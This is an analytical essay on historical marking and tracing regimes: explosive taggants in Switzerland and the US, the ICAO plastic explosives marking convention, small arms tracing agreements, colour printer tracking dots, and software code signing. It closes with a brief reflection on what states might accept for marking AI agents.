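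The Swiss mandate seems to have lasted, though the recent evidence is thin. It was still in force when the European Union's justice commissioner became interested in copying it, after police foiled a 2006 plot to blow up flights from Britain (Swissinfo, *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest*). Microtrace, which now makes the 3M taggant, says on an undated page, *Marking substance for use in explosives*, that Swiss forensic staff have relied on it for over 30 years. That suggests the system was still working after 2010, but Microtrace is a vendor, and its page does not establish what Swiss law requires in 2026.

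### Bombs that no taggant would reach

Examiners found no taggants in three quarters of the Swiss attacks, even though the mandate had been in force for years. Officials attributed this to old stock, foreign and military explosives, and above all sporting gunpowder and fireworks, which were the most common fillings in pipe bombs. From 1989 to 1994, only one of about 60 incidents with black powder involved the tagged kind. Taggants could have put bombers off using tagged powder, but sporting powder was probably also easier to get.

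American bombers used even less of what the pilot had tagged. ATF broke down the fillings in 14,199 bombings and attempted bombings from 1991 to 1995:

| Filling | Incidents | Share | Would a factory taggant reach it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Flammable liquids | 3,399 | 24.0% | No |
| Black or smokeless powder | 3,175 | 22.3% | Only if the law covered gunpowder |
| Undetermined | 2,588 | 18.2% | Unknown |
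| Chemicals | 2,554 | 18.0% | No |
| Fireworks and photoflash powder | 1,715 | 12.1% | Only if the law covered them |
| Other | 586 | 4.1% | In some cases |
| Dynamite and water gels | 140 | 1.0% | Yes |
| Blasting agents | 27 | 0.2% | Only if factory-made |
| C4 and TNT | 15 | 0.1% | Only if the law covered them |

Flammable liquids and chemicals account for 42 per cent of all incidents, or 51 per cent of those in which investigators identified the filling. No rule for explosives factories would have covered these bombs, because their materials came from elsewhere. A law limited to dynamite and similar products would have covered about 1 per cent of incidents.

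Counting incidents understates the harm done by commercial explosives, because many of the other devices were small. Dynamite and water gels made up 5 per cent of incidents between 1976 and 1995 but caused about 14 per cent of bombing deaths between 1979 and 1995. However, the homemade fertiliser-based bomb used in Oklahoma City in 1995, the deadliest attack of the period, killed 168 people, nearly a quarter of those deaths.

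A taggant is also of little use when the police already know who is responsible. British officials told the National Research Council in 1997 that the Irish Republican Army carried out most bombings in England and Northern Ireland and could get large quantities of fertiliser from sympathetic farmers. Tracing the fertiliser to an ordinary farm supplier would have added little, so British officials saw no reason to pay for taggants.

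### The 1998 reports

The Oklahoma City bombing revived American interest in taggants. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required the Treasury, then ATF's parent department, to study them and allowed it to propose a tagging rule if the study supported one. Congress excluded gunpowder from this study but soon ordered a separate study of it. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set up a committee for each study, and both committees reported in 1998.

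The first committee agreed that tagging some explosives was technically feasible but rejected a general requirement, mainly because of cost. The taggant alone would have added between 9 and 16 cents to the cost of each pound of explosive, depending on particle size. That would have raised the price of a premium dynamite, at $1.50 a pound, by 6 to 11 per cent, and the price of the most common blasting agent, at 15 cents a pound, by 60 to 109 per cent.

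At those prices, tagging all 5 billion pounds of American production in 1995 would have cost between $450 million and $815 million a year, before any spending on equipment or records. Tagging only the 88 million pounds of high explosives would have cost about $8 million to $14 million, but it would have covered few bombings.

Scale also caused practical problems. Swiss factories work in batches, but American plants often run continuously, so one code would tend to mix with the next. ATF thought the United States would also need to change codes often to keep the lists of purchasers short, which would mean far more record-keeping.

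The National Research Council therefore recommended immediate research, and a mandate only if bombers began to make greater use of packaged high explosives, including boosters, in attacks that caused death, injury or major damage. The mandate would require tagging those explosives with the best technology that had passed its tests. The committee hoped that a tagged booster might leave enough particles to help trace a large bomb whose main charge was untagged, but nobody had tested this.

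The second committee considered black and smokeless powder, where the case for tagging looked stronger because these powders were used in so many bombs. According to the National Research Council, they were used in about 300 significant bombings a year, which together caused around 10 deaths, 100 injuries and $1 million in property damage. About 6 of the 10 people killed were the bombers or others involved.

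Taggants for these powders would have been fairly cheap. The committee estimated 5 to 50 cents a pound, or about 0.3 to 3 per cent of the price of a $15 can. For the 6 million pounds a year it assumed, the material would have cost between $300,000 and $3 million. That may be a reasonable price for help in solving 300 serious bombings.

The committee still advised against a mandate. It said taggants should be required only if powder bombings became frequent and severe enough to justify tagging, tests showed that the taggants were safe and effective, and the benefits exceeded the costs. It judged that the current number of casualties did not meet the first condition. No taggant had been fully tested in all the powders on sale, and it was impossible to calculate whether the benefits exceeded the costs because neither ATF nor the FBI kept figures on how many bombings the police solved without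 taggants.

The largest unknown cost was the register of sales. Manufacturers generally kept no record of where each lot went after it left the plant, and federal law did not regulate retail sales of smokeless powder. The National Research Council rated the ability to identify the last legal purchaser as low in most cases. It expected that ability to stay low with taggants alone, rise to moderate with better records alone, and become high with both. Taggants alone could still help police match powder from a bomb with powder in a suspect's home, but only after they had found the suspect by other means.

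## Marking treaties for plastic explosives and small arms since 1991

By 1998 no country except Switzerland had adopted identification taggants, according to the National Research Council. Governments were much more willing to require detection markers in plastic explosives, the mouldable kind that armies use for demolition. These markers help people find a bomb but not trace its source. The treaty that requires them is still useful evidence of how states regulate a material that their own armed forces hold.

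### From Lockerbie to Montreal

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The bombers had hidden Semtex, a plastic explosive made in Czechoslovakia, inside a radio cassette player. On the same day British police found about 48 kilograms of Semtex in a London flat, some of it already divided into charges, according to Piera Valdés's *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee* (2025). Valdés is a lawyer reviewing the treaty on marking plastic explosives for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. Less than a year after Lockerbie, a similar bomb destroyed UTA Flight 772 over the Sahara.

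Plastic explosives are waterproof, safe to handle without a detonator and easy to shape to fit inside a household object. They also give off so little vapour that a detector has almost nothing to sense unless the manufacturer adds something that evaporates more easily. The treaty covers mixtures based on explosives whose vapour pressure is below 0.0001 pascals at 25°C, about a billionth of normal air pressure.

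In early 1989 a group of specialists advised ICAO that such an additive was technically possible, and in June the UN Security Council urged the agency to work faster. That autumn Britain, where the Lockerbie bomb had gone off, and Czechoslovakia, which had made the explosive, jointly proposed a treaty. A conference in Montreal adopted the text by consensus on 1 March 1991, and 41 states signed it that day. It took less time to negotiate than any other ICAO treaty.

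The treaty took another seven years to come into force, on 21 June 1998. It needed 35 ratifications, at least five of them from states that made plastic explosives. If not for the second condition, it could have taken effect without covering any factory that made them.

### What the convention requires

ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) requires each party to prevent anyone from making unmarked plastic explosives on its territory or moving them across its borders. Manufacturers' duty to add the marker therefore comes from national law. They must use one of three chemicals, at a concentration in the finished explosive of between 0.2 and 1 per cent by mass, depending on the chemical. They must also spread it evenly through the material, which makes it much harder to separate from the explosive than a code printed on the wrapper. An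 explosive whose normal formula already contains enough of one of the chemicals counts as marked.

The original list had a fourth chemical, which the parties deleted in 2002. In 2005 they raised the minimum concentration of another, DMNB, from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

Explosives that already existed were a harder problem. Each party must ensure that their owners destroy them, use them up for legitimate purposes, mark them or make them permanently ineffective. The deadline depends on who holds the explosives and on when the treaty took effect for that country:

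| Unmarked stock | Time allowed | First parties (1998) | Russia (2007) | Iran (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held by anyone except the military or police | 3 years | June 2001 | November 2010 | August 2029 |
| Held by the military or police, not built into a device | 15 years | June 2013 | November 2022 | August 2041 |
| Already built into a military device | No limit | None | None | None |

The last row covers shells, mines, missiles, grenades and similar weapons. Producer states could also keep building unmarked explosives into such devices for three years. Small quantities for research, training and forensic work are exempt, and military and police authorities may move their remaining unmarked stocks across borders for purposes consistent with the treaty.

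The convention set up a commission of 15 to 19 explosives experts with only technical duties. The commission follows developments in making, marking and detecting explosives, and recommends changes to the list of chemicals. A change takes effect unless five or more parties object within 90 days. Neither the commission nor ICAO can inspect a factory or check that a state has destroyed its old stocks. Piera Valdés contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an international organisation inspects sites.

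Even the technical work has nearly stopped. The commission did not meet between 2010 and 2021, according to ICAO's *Review of the Role of the International Explosives Technical Commission* (2024), and no change to the list has passed since 2005. ICAO's governing council decided in March 2024 that the commission had done the job it was created for. ICAO's *Provisional Agenda of the 40th Session of the Legal Committee* (2026) scheduled a discussion for October 2026 on whether to abolish the commission or give it a new role. Abolishing it would remove the body that proposes updates to the technical rules, so the rules might not cover a new type of plastic explosive.

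### Who joined and why

The convention had 156 parties in September 2025. Iran joined on 30 June 2026, according to ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026), apparently bringing the total to 157. Twenty-five parties have declared that they produce plastic explosives, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and India.

China is the most important country outside the convention. It took part in the 1991 negotiations but never signed. Within China, the convention applies only in Hong Kong, which China has declared is not a producer. ICAO's list of parties, *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection*, shows that Israel and Pakistan signed on the first day but had not ratified by April 2023. North Korea is not on the list. If these countries make unmarked plastic explosives, the parties' only defence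 under the treaty is to keep them out.

Some producers took years to join. The Soviet Union signed in 1991, but Russia did not ratify until 2007. Poland joined in 2006, and Australia and Sweden in 2007.

The convention was easy to accept partly because only the few producer states had to change what their factories made. Every country with an airline also had an interest in stopping bombs on aircraft, and political pressure was intense after two such attacks in under a year. The additive was probably cheap, too. A kilogram of explosive needs at most 10 grams of it, and manufacturers avoid the two tasks that made identification taggants expensive, changing a code between batches and recording which customer received which batch.

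Every producer chooses from the same three marking chemicals, so finding one of them does not reveal which country made the explosive, let alone which government supplied it to a bomber. During the negotiations, some states wanted additional ways to identify manufacturers and some wanted to cover other explosives, but the treaty includes neither.

The Soviet Union, the United States, France, China and others who opposed a wider treaty argued that the technical work had covered only plastic and sheet explosives, and that states would ratify a narrow text faster. These arguments were reasonable in 1991, though they may not have been the only reasons. The conference record doesn't show that states rejected identification to protect themselves. Piera Valdés can only speculate about the choice, and that speculation also concerns speed.

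Czechoslovakia's role also suggests that a government can tolerate people knowing that its factory made an explosive, at least when somebody else used it. The country helped to propose the treaty after forensic analysis had identified its explosive at Lockerbie, even though the explosive contained no marker.

Libya joined in October 2002, less than two years after a Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the Lockerbie bombing. Membership required little of Libya, which declared that it did not produce plastic explosives and so had no production line to change. No one would inspect its stocks either. Such low demands can attract even a state whose officer carried out the kind of attack the convention was meant to prevent, but they also make membership weak evidence that the state has changed its behaviour.

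### Whether it prevented attacks

Piera Valdés writes that the convention substantially reduced unmarked stocks and significantly improved aviation security, but gives no figures for either. The first claim is plausible, because most producer states joined and new production in those states should be marked. ICAO does not verify what the parties do, so a stronger conclusion is hard to support.

The available data on compliance is poor. In 2000 ICAO found that only 50 states had passed national laws to implement its aviation security treaties, and Piera Valdés infers that compliance with the plastic explosives convention is probably limited too. That inference is shaky because the count is 26 years old, covers several treaties together and dates from only two years after the convention came into force. A missing law also matters much more in a country with an explosives factory than in one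 without, though both need to control imports and old stocks. A more useful figure would be how many of the 25 declared producers enforce the rule at their factories.

ICAO surveyed the parties in 2021 to get better information. It asked how far they had implemented the convention, whether they had trouble complying and how well their screening equipment detected unmarked explosives. The answers were too poor to support any conclusions. Andorra had declared when it joined that it lacked the means to control imported explosives effectively. It promised to buy only from other parties, so that the country of origin or transit would already have checked the explosives.

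Even with perfect compliance, it would be hard to tell whether marking reduced attacks. Airports now use many kinds of detection equipment that rely only partly on the added chemicals, though police and forensic laboratories may depend on them more. A drop in bombings with plastic explosives could therefore be due to better scanners or to tighter security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bombers have also moved towards homemade explosives. Marking may have pushed them away from Semtex, in which case it worked but some of the danger moved elsewhere, or homemade explosives may have been easier to get.

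A more useful test would be what share of the plastic explosives police recover each year is marked. If the treaty works, that share should rise as old stocks run out, and nearly all explosives made recently in member states should be marked. This would not measure how many attacks were prevented, but it would show whether the explosives obtained by the people the treaty is meant to stop are marked.

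### Small arms and the country of manufacture

The UN agreements on small arms go further, because their marks identify a source. The Firearms Protocol, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 2001, obliges the states that ratify it to require manufacturers to mark each gun either with the maker's name, the country or place of manufacture and a serial number, or with a code that lets other states identify the country of manufacture. Imported guns need a further mark showing the country of import and, where possible, the year. States must keep tracing information for at least ten years.

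The International Tracing Instrument of 2005 applies to all UN members but is a political commitment, not a treaty. It also covers light weapons, such as heavy machine guns and portable missile launchers. States agreed to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records, including import and export records, for at least 20. If police or peacekeepers find an illicit weapon, the government concerned can use the marks to ask the country of manufacture or import where the weapon went next. The request then follows the chain of sales, as in an American trace, but it must pass through a government for each border the weapon crossed.

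Both agreements make allowances for governments' own weapons. The Firearms Protocol does not apply to transactions between states, or to other state transfers where applying it would prejudice a state's right to act in the interest of national security. It does require a mark when a gun moves permanently from government stocks into civilian hands. Under the Tracing Instrument, weapons that armed forces and police already held in 2005 should carry marks, but the marks need not meet the full standard for newly made arms.

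The Tracing Instrument also lets a state delay, limit or refuse its answer to a trace request to protect a criminal investigation or confidential information, or for reasons of national security. The response rate would therefore be a poor measure of compliance. A government could achieve a high response rate by answering every request about guns that criminals bought in shops, and still be within the rules when it refused the few requests about weapons that its own intelligence service had delivered to a militia.

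When a weapon has no legible mark, the maker may have failed to apply one, in which case the fault lies with the maker and perhaps with the state that owns the factory. But anyone who has held the weapon since could have removed a mark, so a field investigator has to look for signs of removal before drawing any conclusion about a government.

States met in New York from 1 to 5 June 2026 to discuss how to carry out the Tracing Instrument, according to UN Transcripts (2026). A technical group met alongside them to consider changes in how small arms are designed and made, according to UN Transcripts' *Programme of Action on Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2026). Such changes can affect where a manufacturer can put a lasting mark.

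### Marks on an industry and marks on a state

In the small arms agreements, governments accepted a mark that reveals something about them, the name of the country of manufacture. That name is rarely very damaging, because a gun can pass through many hands in many countries before anyone recovers it. The damaging information is in the register, which records who received the weapon from the government. Under the Tracing Instrument, each state keeps its own register and decides, on security grounds, when to open it.

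The plastic explosives convention gives states similar freedom. It restricts what their factories make and what private owners keep, but it lets armed forces hold unmarked explosives for 15 years, or indefinitely if they are built into devices, with no outside inspection. The convention may reduce the chance that a thief or a corrupt officer passes unmarked explosives to a bomber, but it does much less to stop a government that wants to supply one. The National Research Council similarly thought that adding identification taggants to commercial explosives would be of little value in countries such as Israel, where the major bombs contained homemade explosives or explosives from states that supported terrorism.

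These comparisons cover what the agreements permit, and a government might disclose more than it has to. But they give a reasonable idea of what states would sign for AI agents. It seems that even rival states could agree to make companies mark the agents they host. A register that let foreign investigators look up the agents of a state's intelligence service would go well beyond anything in these three agreements.

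## Tracking dots in colour printers since 1993

Many colour laser printers and copiers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page, which police can use to find the machine that printed it. Printer makers added the dots under a private understanding with central banks, whereas gunmakers number their products because a published law requires it. For about ten years, few outsiders knew about the dots.

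Much of the evidence about how this happened comes from papers that the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, released in December 2008. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained them through a freedom of information request.

### The central banks and the copier makers

In January 1993 the central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2) with Australia and a conference of European banknote printers. Its task was to find ways to stop people counterfeiting banknotes with colour copiers, or with scanners attached to personal computers. Armand (1995), who chaired its steering committee, described the first two and a half years of work in a letter to Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve.

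Members of the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA) made all the world's colour copiers at the time, so the group had few companies to persuade. The Bank of Japan suggested involving them. The central banks mainly wanted copiers to recognise banknotes and block copying, and two technologies for this were still in development. The JBMA had also "voluntarily developed" a tracing system, already working by July 1995, that let police find the specific machine used to make a counterfeit.

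The makers had reason to volunteer, because a Japanese company that sold most of its copiers abroad could not ignore the possibility of legal requirements. In the same papers, the steering committee expected that governments might eventually need laws, especially to keep out imported copiers without adequate protection against counterfeiting. SSG-2 also proposed that each country look into requiring the new features by law, according to American minutes from that July (Ferguson (1995), in *ACD Steering Committee Meeting*).

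But the makers could also refuse a technology. The JBMA resisted one of the two recognition technologies, which used microwaves to detect special fibres in the banknote paper, because it had no experience with microwaves in copiers. Stone (1998), in *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting*, told the group's members that the JBMA had signed a memorandum to put the other one in all new production lines from January 1997. That summary mentions no memorandum for the tracing system, so it is unclear whether the makers ever promised in writing to keep it.

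A 1998 US government solicitation said that "any color printer must include a tracing system", as a backup in case the recognition technology failed. The Associated Press obtained the document, and a blog post, *At CNN, "U.S. offers download of new $50 bill"* (2004), quotes the passage. A solicitation invites companies to bid for government work, so it is not evidence that the law required every printer to carry the mark.

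The usual starting date of 1993 is also an inference. *Tracking dots in printers*, an undated blog history based on the released papers, says only that the system "seems" to have begun that year. Other accounts put the origin earlier. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code* (2017), Xerox created its own code some 20 years before the press learned of it in 2004, and other companies followed. Both accounts could be right if Xerox first marked pages on its own and the Japanese makers built a shared system later.

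### Who could read the code

The JBMA gave governments decoding software called Bitmap on floppy disks. In 1997 it proposed to start charging for upgrades. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) enclosed the JBMA's draft rules in a letter to the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. Under the draft, only a country's central bank or central police headquarters could apply. The JBMA would confirm the applicant's identity through SSG-2 or the country's embassy in Japan. A named custodian would then have to promise to record any further copies and keep the software away from criminals.

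The first upgrade would cost each country 500,000 yen, about $4,000 at the time. The draft budget was based on 22 countries paying in 1998 and eight more in 1999, with total spending of 29 million yen, or roughly $240,000, over six years. At 500,000 yen per company, the total contribution the JBMA expected from makers implies ten companies. The budget covered only the software and its support, but it shows how cheaply governments could share a reading tool when so few companies made the machines.

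A page headed *Distribution list of the Tracing System* records deliveries to 11 countries between May and September 1998. The rest of the list is handwritten and hard to read. *Tracking dots in printers* counts 23 countries, which is plausible given the JBMA's budget. Six of the 11, including Morocco, Latvia and South Korea, are not among the participants listed in the minutes of SSG-2's June 1998 meeting (Bank for International Settlements, 1998). So access had spread well beyond the governments running the scheme.

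The papers are less clear about what the software did. The JBMA's draft rules describe it as designed to identify the specific copier. The blog history concludes that it revealed only the manufacturer, and that police then had to ask the manufacturer about the machine. The second account fits better with Stone's statement that makers would keep helping to identify specific copiers at no extra cost. The minutes also record a request that delegates report any maker that caused problems over such inquiries, but they do not record that any had.

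The JBMA's role in compiling the codes is uncertain too. According to the blog history, each maker sent it a list of codes every year, but the yearly list mentioned in the draft rules is of contact people at the makers. The JBMA presumably still needed some information about codes to update the software for new models. The 1997 letter refers to a second tracing system, "Add-Dot", without explaining it. The blog history uses "Bitmap" as the name for the yellow dots, but the letter does not make clear which of the two systems produced them.

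### How the secret came out

In March 1994 a member of an internet mailing list asked whether colour copiers hid a signature in their output, because the Secret Service had found a stolen copier surprisingly quickly. Another member replied that this was "an urban legend" and that Canon's CLC copiers had no such signature (*Color Copiers* (1994)). Five years later, *Forensic Evidence Relative to Canon Full-Colour Photocopies* (Shell, 1999) described a case in which examiners used Canon's code to link a CLC550 copier to counterfeit Canadian banknotes. Specialists could read about the system in a forensic journal while the public still knew almost nothing about it.

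In 2004 Canon received a Big Brother Award in Germany, a prize for invading privacy, for secretly adding a code to printed pages. Dutch police then confirmed that they used such codes to trace printers through the chain of sellers, according to EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004). In November PC World published the article that made the dots widely known, *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents*. In it, Xerox researcher Peter Crean described the dots, and a Secret Service specialist confirmed that the government used them.

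EFF then asked its supporters to print test pages and send them in. Its researchers compared the dots and found a simple way to read the pattern on Xerox's DocuColor line. They published the result in October 2005 as *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code.

### From a page to a buyer

The dots on a DocuColor page encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. They sit in a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, about an inch by half an inch, which the printer repeats over the whole page. A dot stands for a one and a blank for a zero. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, one row and one column serve only to catch errors. The printer fills them so that nearly every row and column has an odd number of dots. If someone misreads a single dot, the count comes out even in both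 its row and its column, which shows where the mistake is. The other 98 positions can hold 14 numbers, but the printer typically uses only ten.

The code is part of the printed image, so it is more strongly bound to the page than a label would be. But it identifies a machine and contains no name, so police need sales records to find the buyer. According to a 2005 EFF paper, investigators usually read the maker and serial number from the page, then ask the distributor that sold the machine to look up who bought it.

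Those records varied a lot in quality. A spokesperson for dabs.com, a large British online retailer, told the legal news service OUT-LAW that the company had not known about the dots. But it tracked goods through its warehouse by serial number, so it could have found the delivery address. *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* (Canton, 2008) describes a Dutch railway police investigation into forged train tickets. The police knew the exact printer model, but the distributor's records showed only which batch the printer had come in, so they received sales details for about 100 machines.

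Many people may also share one machine. Several of the Xerox pages that EFF first studied came from copy shops in San Francisco, so a trace would have led only to a shop with many customers. The printed date and time might have helped identify the customer if the shop had kept receipts or camera footage.

Police can also use the dots to confirm a suspicion about a machine they have already found. In the Canadian case, investigators had seized bundles of counterfeit notes at a home and suspected a particular copier. Decoding the dots linked the copier to the notes, and traces of a banknote image on its drum supported the result. Stone called the tracing system a success with "a number of Police Forces" but didn't say how many cases there were. The released papers therefore don't show how often the dots led police to a suspect they would otherwise have missed.

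### How many printers carry the dots

The best public list of marked machines is EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, which EFF has stopped updating. It has 199 entries from 18 makers, and most of the results come from EFF's own tests. Sixteen of the makers had at least one model with visible dots:

| Maker | Dots seen | No dots seen | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hewlett-Packard | 39 | 12 | 0 |
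| Konica Minolta | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Toshiba | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Canon | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Xerox | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Oki | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Samsung | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Eleven others | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **136** | **53** | **10** |

EFF saw dots, or had a report of them, for 68 per cent of the entries on its list. The list is evidence that the practice extended across most of the industry, but the percentage is not an estimate of the share of printers in use that print dots, because volunteers tested whatever they had access to and many entries are versions of the same model. One reason the practice spread is that a few companies, including Canon, Toshiba and Ricoh, made the internal print engines for many other brands, according to EDRi.

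An entry of "no" in EFF's list means only that EFF saw no yellow dots. Makers could use other kinds of forensic mark, which EFF had no way to test for. For example, it saw no dots from the Hewlett-Packard Color LaserJet 8500, but suspected some other mark because most of the company's other colour laser printers had dots. An entry of "yes" could also be wrong, since a badly calibrated printer can leave stray dots. By 2017 EFF thought it likely that all recent colour laser printers added some tracking code, including the models it had listed as having no dots. It based this partly on government papers suggesting that all the major makers had joined a secret agreement, though it had not been able to confirm that agreement.

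Richter, Escher and colleagues in Dresden later examined a larger set of pages for *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018). They found four different code patterns in 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 makers, according to Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots*. This is another reason to distrust a finding of no dots, because someone looking for one pattern could overlook another. EFF had a similar problem in 2005, when it could see the dots on Canon pages but not interpret them, because they did not form a rectangle like Xerox's.

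### From banknotes to other documents

Central banks had justified the system as a protection for banknotes, but the dots could also be used to trace other printed documents. The Dutch police were using them on train tickets in 2004. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported work on a register of Bitmap information in 2000. In 2003 it won funding for a central database that would also hold personal data on people and companies connected with a case. By 2007 Europol was handling more Bitmap requests about documents than about forged euros, according to the blog history *Tracking dots in printers*, the only source for this claim. The claim is good evidence that the use of the dots spread, but the "documents" may largely have been forged identity papers, and it does not show that police were tracing leaflets or letters.

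American officials gave slightly different accounts of the limits on their use of the dots. A Secret Service spokesman called the dots "strictly a countermeasure" against counterfeiting in TribLive's *Group cracks color printer tracking code*. His colleague in the PC World article had said that the agency used them only in the case of "a criminal act". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Printer Fingerprints*, a post on a legal blog, pointed out that this phrase could mean forgery alone or any crime. Crean told EFF that Xerox identified machines for the Secret Service only when the page was suspected counterfeit currency.

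EFF mainly objected that nobody outside could enforce these promises. No law stopped the Secret Service from tracing other documents, so customers were protected only by the maker's privacy policy, if it had one (EFF). People who print anonymous political pamphlets depend on that protection, and Xerox's policy would not bind a foreign government that learned to read the dots. The European Union's justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, later said that tracing people through printed pages might violate their rights to privacy and data protection. A Dutch minister agreed that makers should tell customers about the code but did not require it, according to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* (2005).

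The counterfeiting problem was real, though. According to a newspaper column reposted as *Privacy worries?*, the Secret Service said in 2005 that copiers and printers produced 56 per cent of counterfeit currency, up from 1 per cent ten years earlier. The central banks had therefore acted while copied notes were still rare, and had correctly predicted where the threat would come from. Ordinary readers also cannot learn anything about a printer's owner from the dots, because they have no access to sales records.

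But the rise to 56 per cent happened while the tracing system was running, so the dots did not stop counterfeiters from moving to office machines, though the rise might have been faster without the dots. The Department of the Treasury (1998) complained about counterfeits from inkjet printers as well as colour copiers. As far as EFF knew, inkjets did not deliberately encode a serial number, though Shell mentions protection against counterfeiting in one Canon inkjet system. Most inkjets therefore probably printed no tracing marks, and the 56 per cent figure does not separate them from machines that did.

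### The Reality Winner case

In the best-known case, Reality Winner, a contractor at an American intelligence agency, leaked a classified report to The Intercept, a news site, in May 2017. The site published a copy of the pages. An outside researcher read the dots on that copy and found the printer's serial number and a printing date of 9 May, according to Techdirt's *How Document-Tracking Dots Helped The FBI Track Down Russian Hacking Doc Leaker* (2017). An agency that logged every print job could have matched that information to one employee.

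*Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), the FBI agent's sworn statement in support of the arrest, describes how Winner was identified through printing logs and emails, and never mentions the dots. The Intercept had sent the agency a copy of the report while checking the story. Creases in the pages suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency's logs showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner among them had exchanged emails with the news outlet from a work computer. She admitted the leak when the agent questioned her on 3 June.

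The emails concerned a request for a podcast transcript, which weakened them as evidence. The envelope's postmark gave investigators another clue. A reporter had told a second contractor that it was from Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived, and the contractor told the agency, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*.

Garrick says in his affidavit that he left out some of what he knew, so the agency may have read the dots as well. But the access logs and the postmark may well have been enough without them. Outsiders could read the dots from a copy published online, but the case is poor evidence that the dots caught Winner. The printout was also unusually easy to trace, because the employer kept a record of who printed what. A retailer's sales records would have identified only the agency that bought the printer.

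### What secrecy did for compliance

Secrecy made it easier to get the mark onto pages, because counterfeiters who did not know about the dots had no reason to avoid them and customers could not seek out a printer that lacked them. Armand's 1995 summary shows that the central banks understood the advantage of keeping counterfeiters unaware, at least for the hidden mark on banknotes that made copiers refuse to copy them. It warned that people might get around that system if they learned what the mark was for.

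Publication enabled countermeasures, and it also let EFF's volunteers and the Dresden researchers audit the scheme by checking which machines left a code. Before that, customers had to rely on the makers and the Secret Service, neither of which had told them that the code existed.

Printer makers seem to have kept adding tracking dots after the practice became public. In 2015 EFF offered to publish a statement from any manufacturer that did not track its customers' pages, and its list includes none. A maker might have stayed silent for other reasons, but an untraceable printer would have had some appeal to privacy-minded buyers, and EFF was offering free publicity. The makers' compliance therefore probably depended less on secrecy than on their small number and their shared interest in avoiding import bans.

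## Code-signing requirements since 1996

Governments and central banks got marks onto guns and printed pages through the manufacturers. That does not work for software, because anyone with a computer can write and publish a program. Microsoft, Apple and Google instead have their operating systems check for a publisher's digital signature when a user installs or opens a program. If there is no valid signature, the system may warn the user or block the program.

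### How a signature works

A publisher first generates two mathematically related keys, both very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot feasibly make one.

A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the publisher applies to a certificate authority, an organisation that checks publishers' identities. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate, a small file containing the publisher's name and public key, and signs it with its own private key.

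To sign a program, the publisher computes its fingerprint, or hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint is 256 bits long whatever the size of the program. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second program with the same one. The publisher signs the fingerprint with its private key and distributes the program with the signature and its certificate.

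The user's computer first calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to confirm that the signature matches. It then checks the certificate. A second authority may have vouched for the first, and a third for the second, but the chain must end at a root certificate that the computer already trusts. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study of signing on Windows by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, notes that each operating system has its own store of these roots.

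A signature is tied to its program much more tightly than a number plate is to a car, because a signature copied to another program doesn't match that program's fingerprint. Records of publishers are less orderly than vehicle registers. Each authority keeps its own records of the publishers it has checked, and Kim and colleagues found no official list of code-signing certificates, or even of the organisations that can issue them.

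### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It identifies the publisher only if the certificate authority checked the name properly and the publisher kept the key secret. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, documents how criminals have exploited both weaknesses to sign malware.

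A signature does not prove that a program is safe. In June 1996 Fred McLain published Exploder, a small program that ran from a web page, shut down Windows 95 and switched off the computer. In August he signed it with a certificate for individual publishers, according to Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996). The signature was genuine and provided a name to hold responsible, but Exploder still switched off people's computers.

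A trace from a code signature leads to the program's publisher, whereas a gun trace ends with a buyer. The signature contains no information about who bought or ran the program.

### Time-stamps and revocation

Certificates expire, but people use old programs for years. A publisher can therefore send the program's fingerprint to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. If that time falls within the certificate's life, computers can keep accepting the signature after the certificate expires.

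The drawback is that the signature on malware can also stay valid indefinitely, unless the certificate authority revokes the certificate. An authority may do this because someone stole the private key or because it issued the certificate by mistake. In 2001 VeriSign, an American certificate authority, issued two certificates in the name of "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there.

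The certificate authority publishes revocations in lists that computers download, and can also run a server that answers queries about individual certificates. Kim and colleagues explain that the authority must keep this information up to date even after a certificate expires, because time-stamped programs still depend on it. An offline computer cannot receive new revocations.

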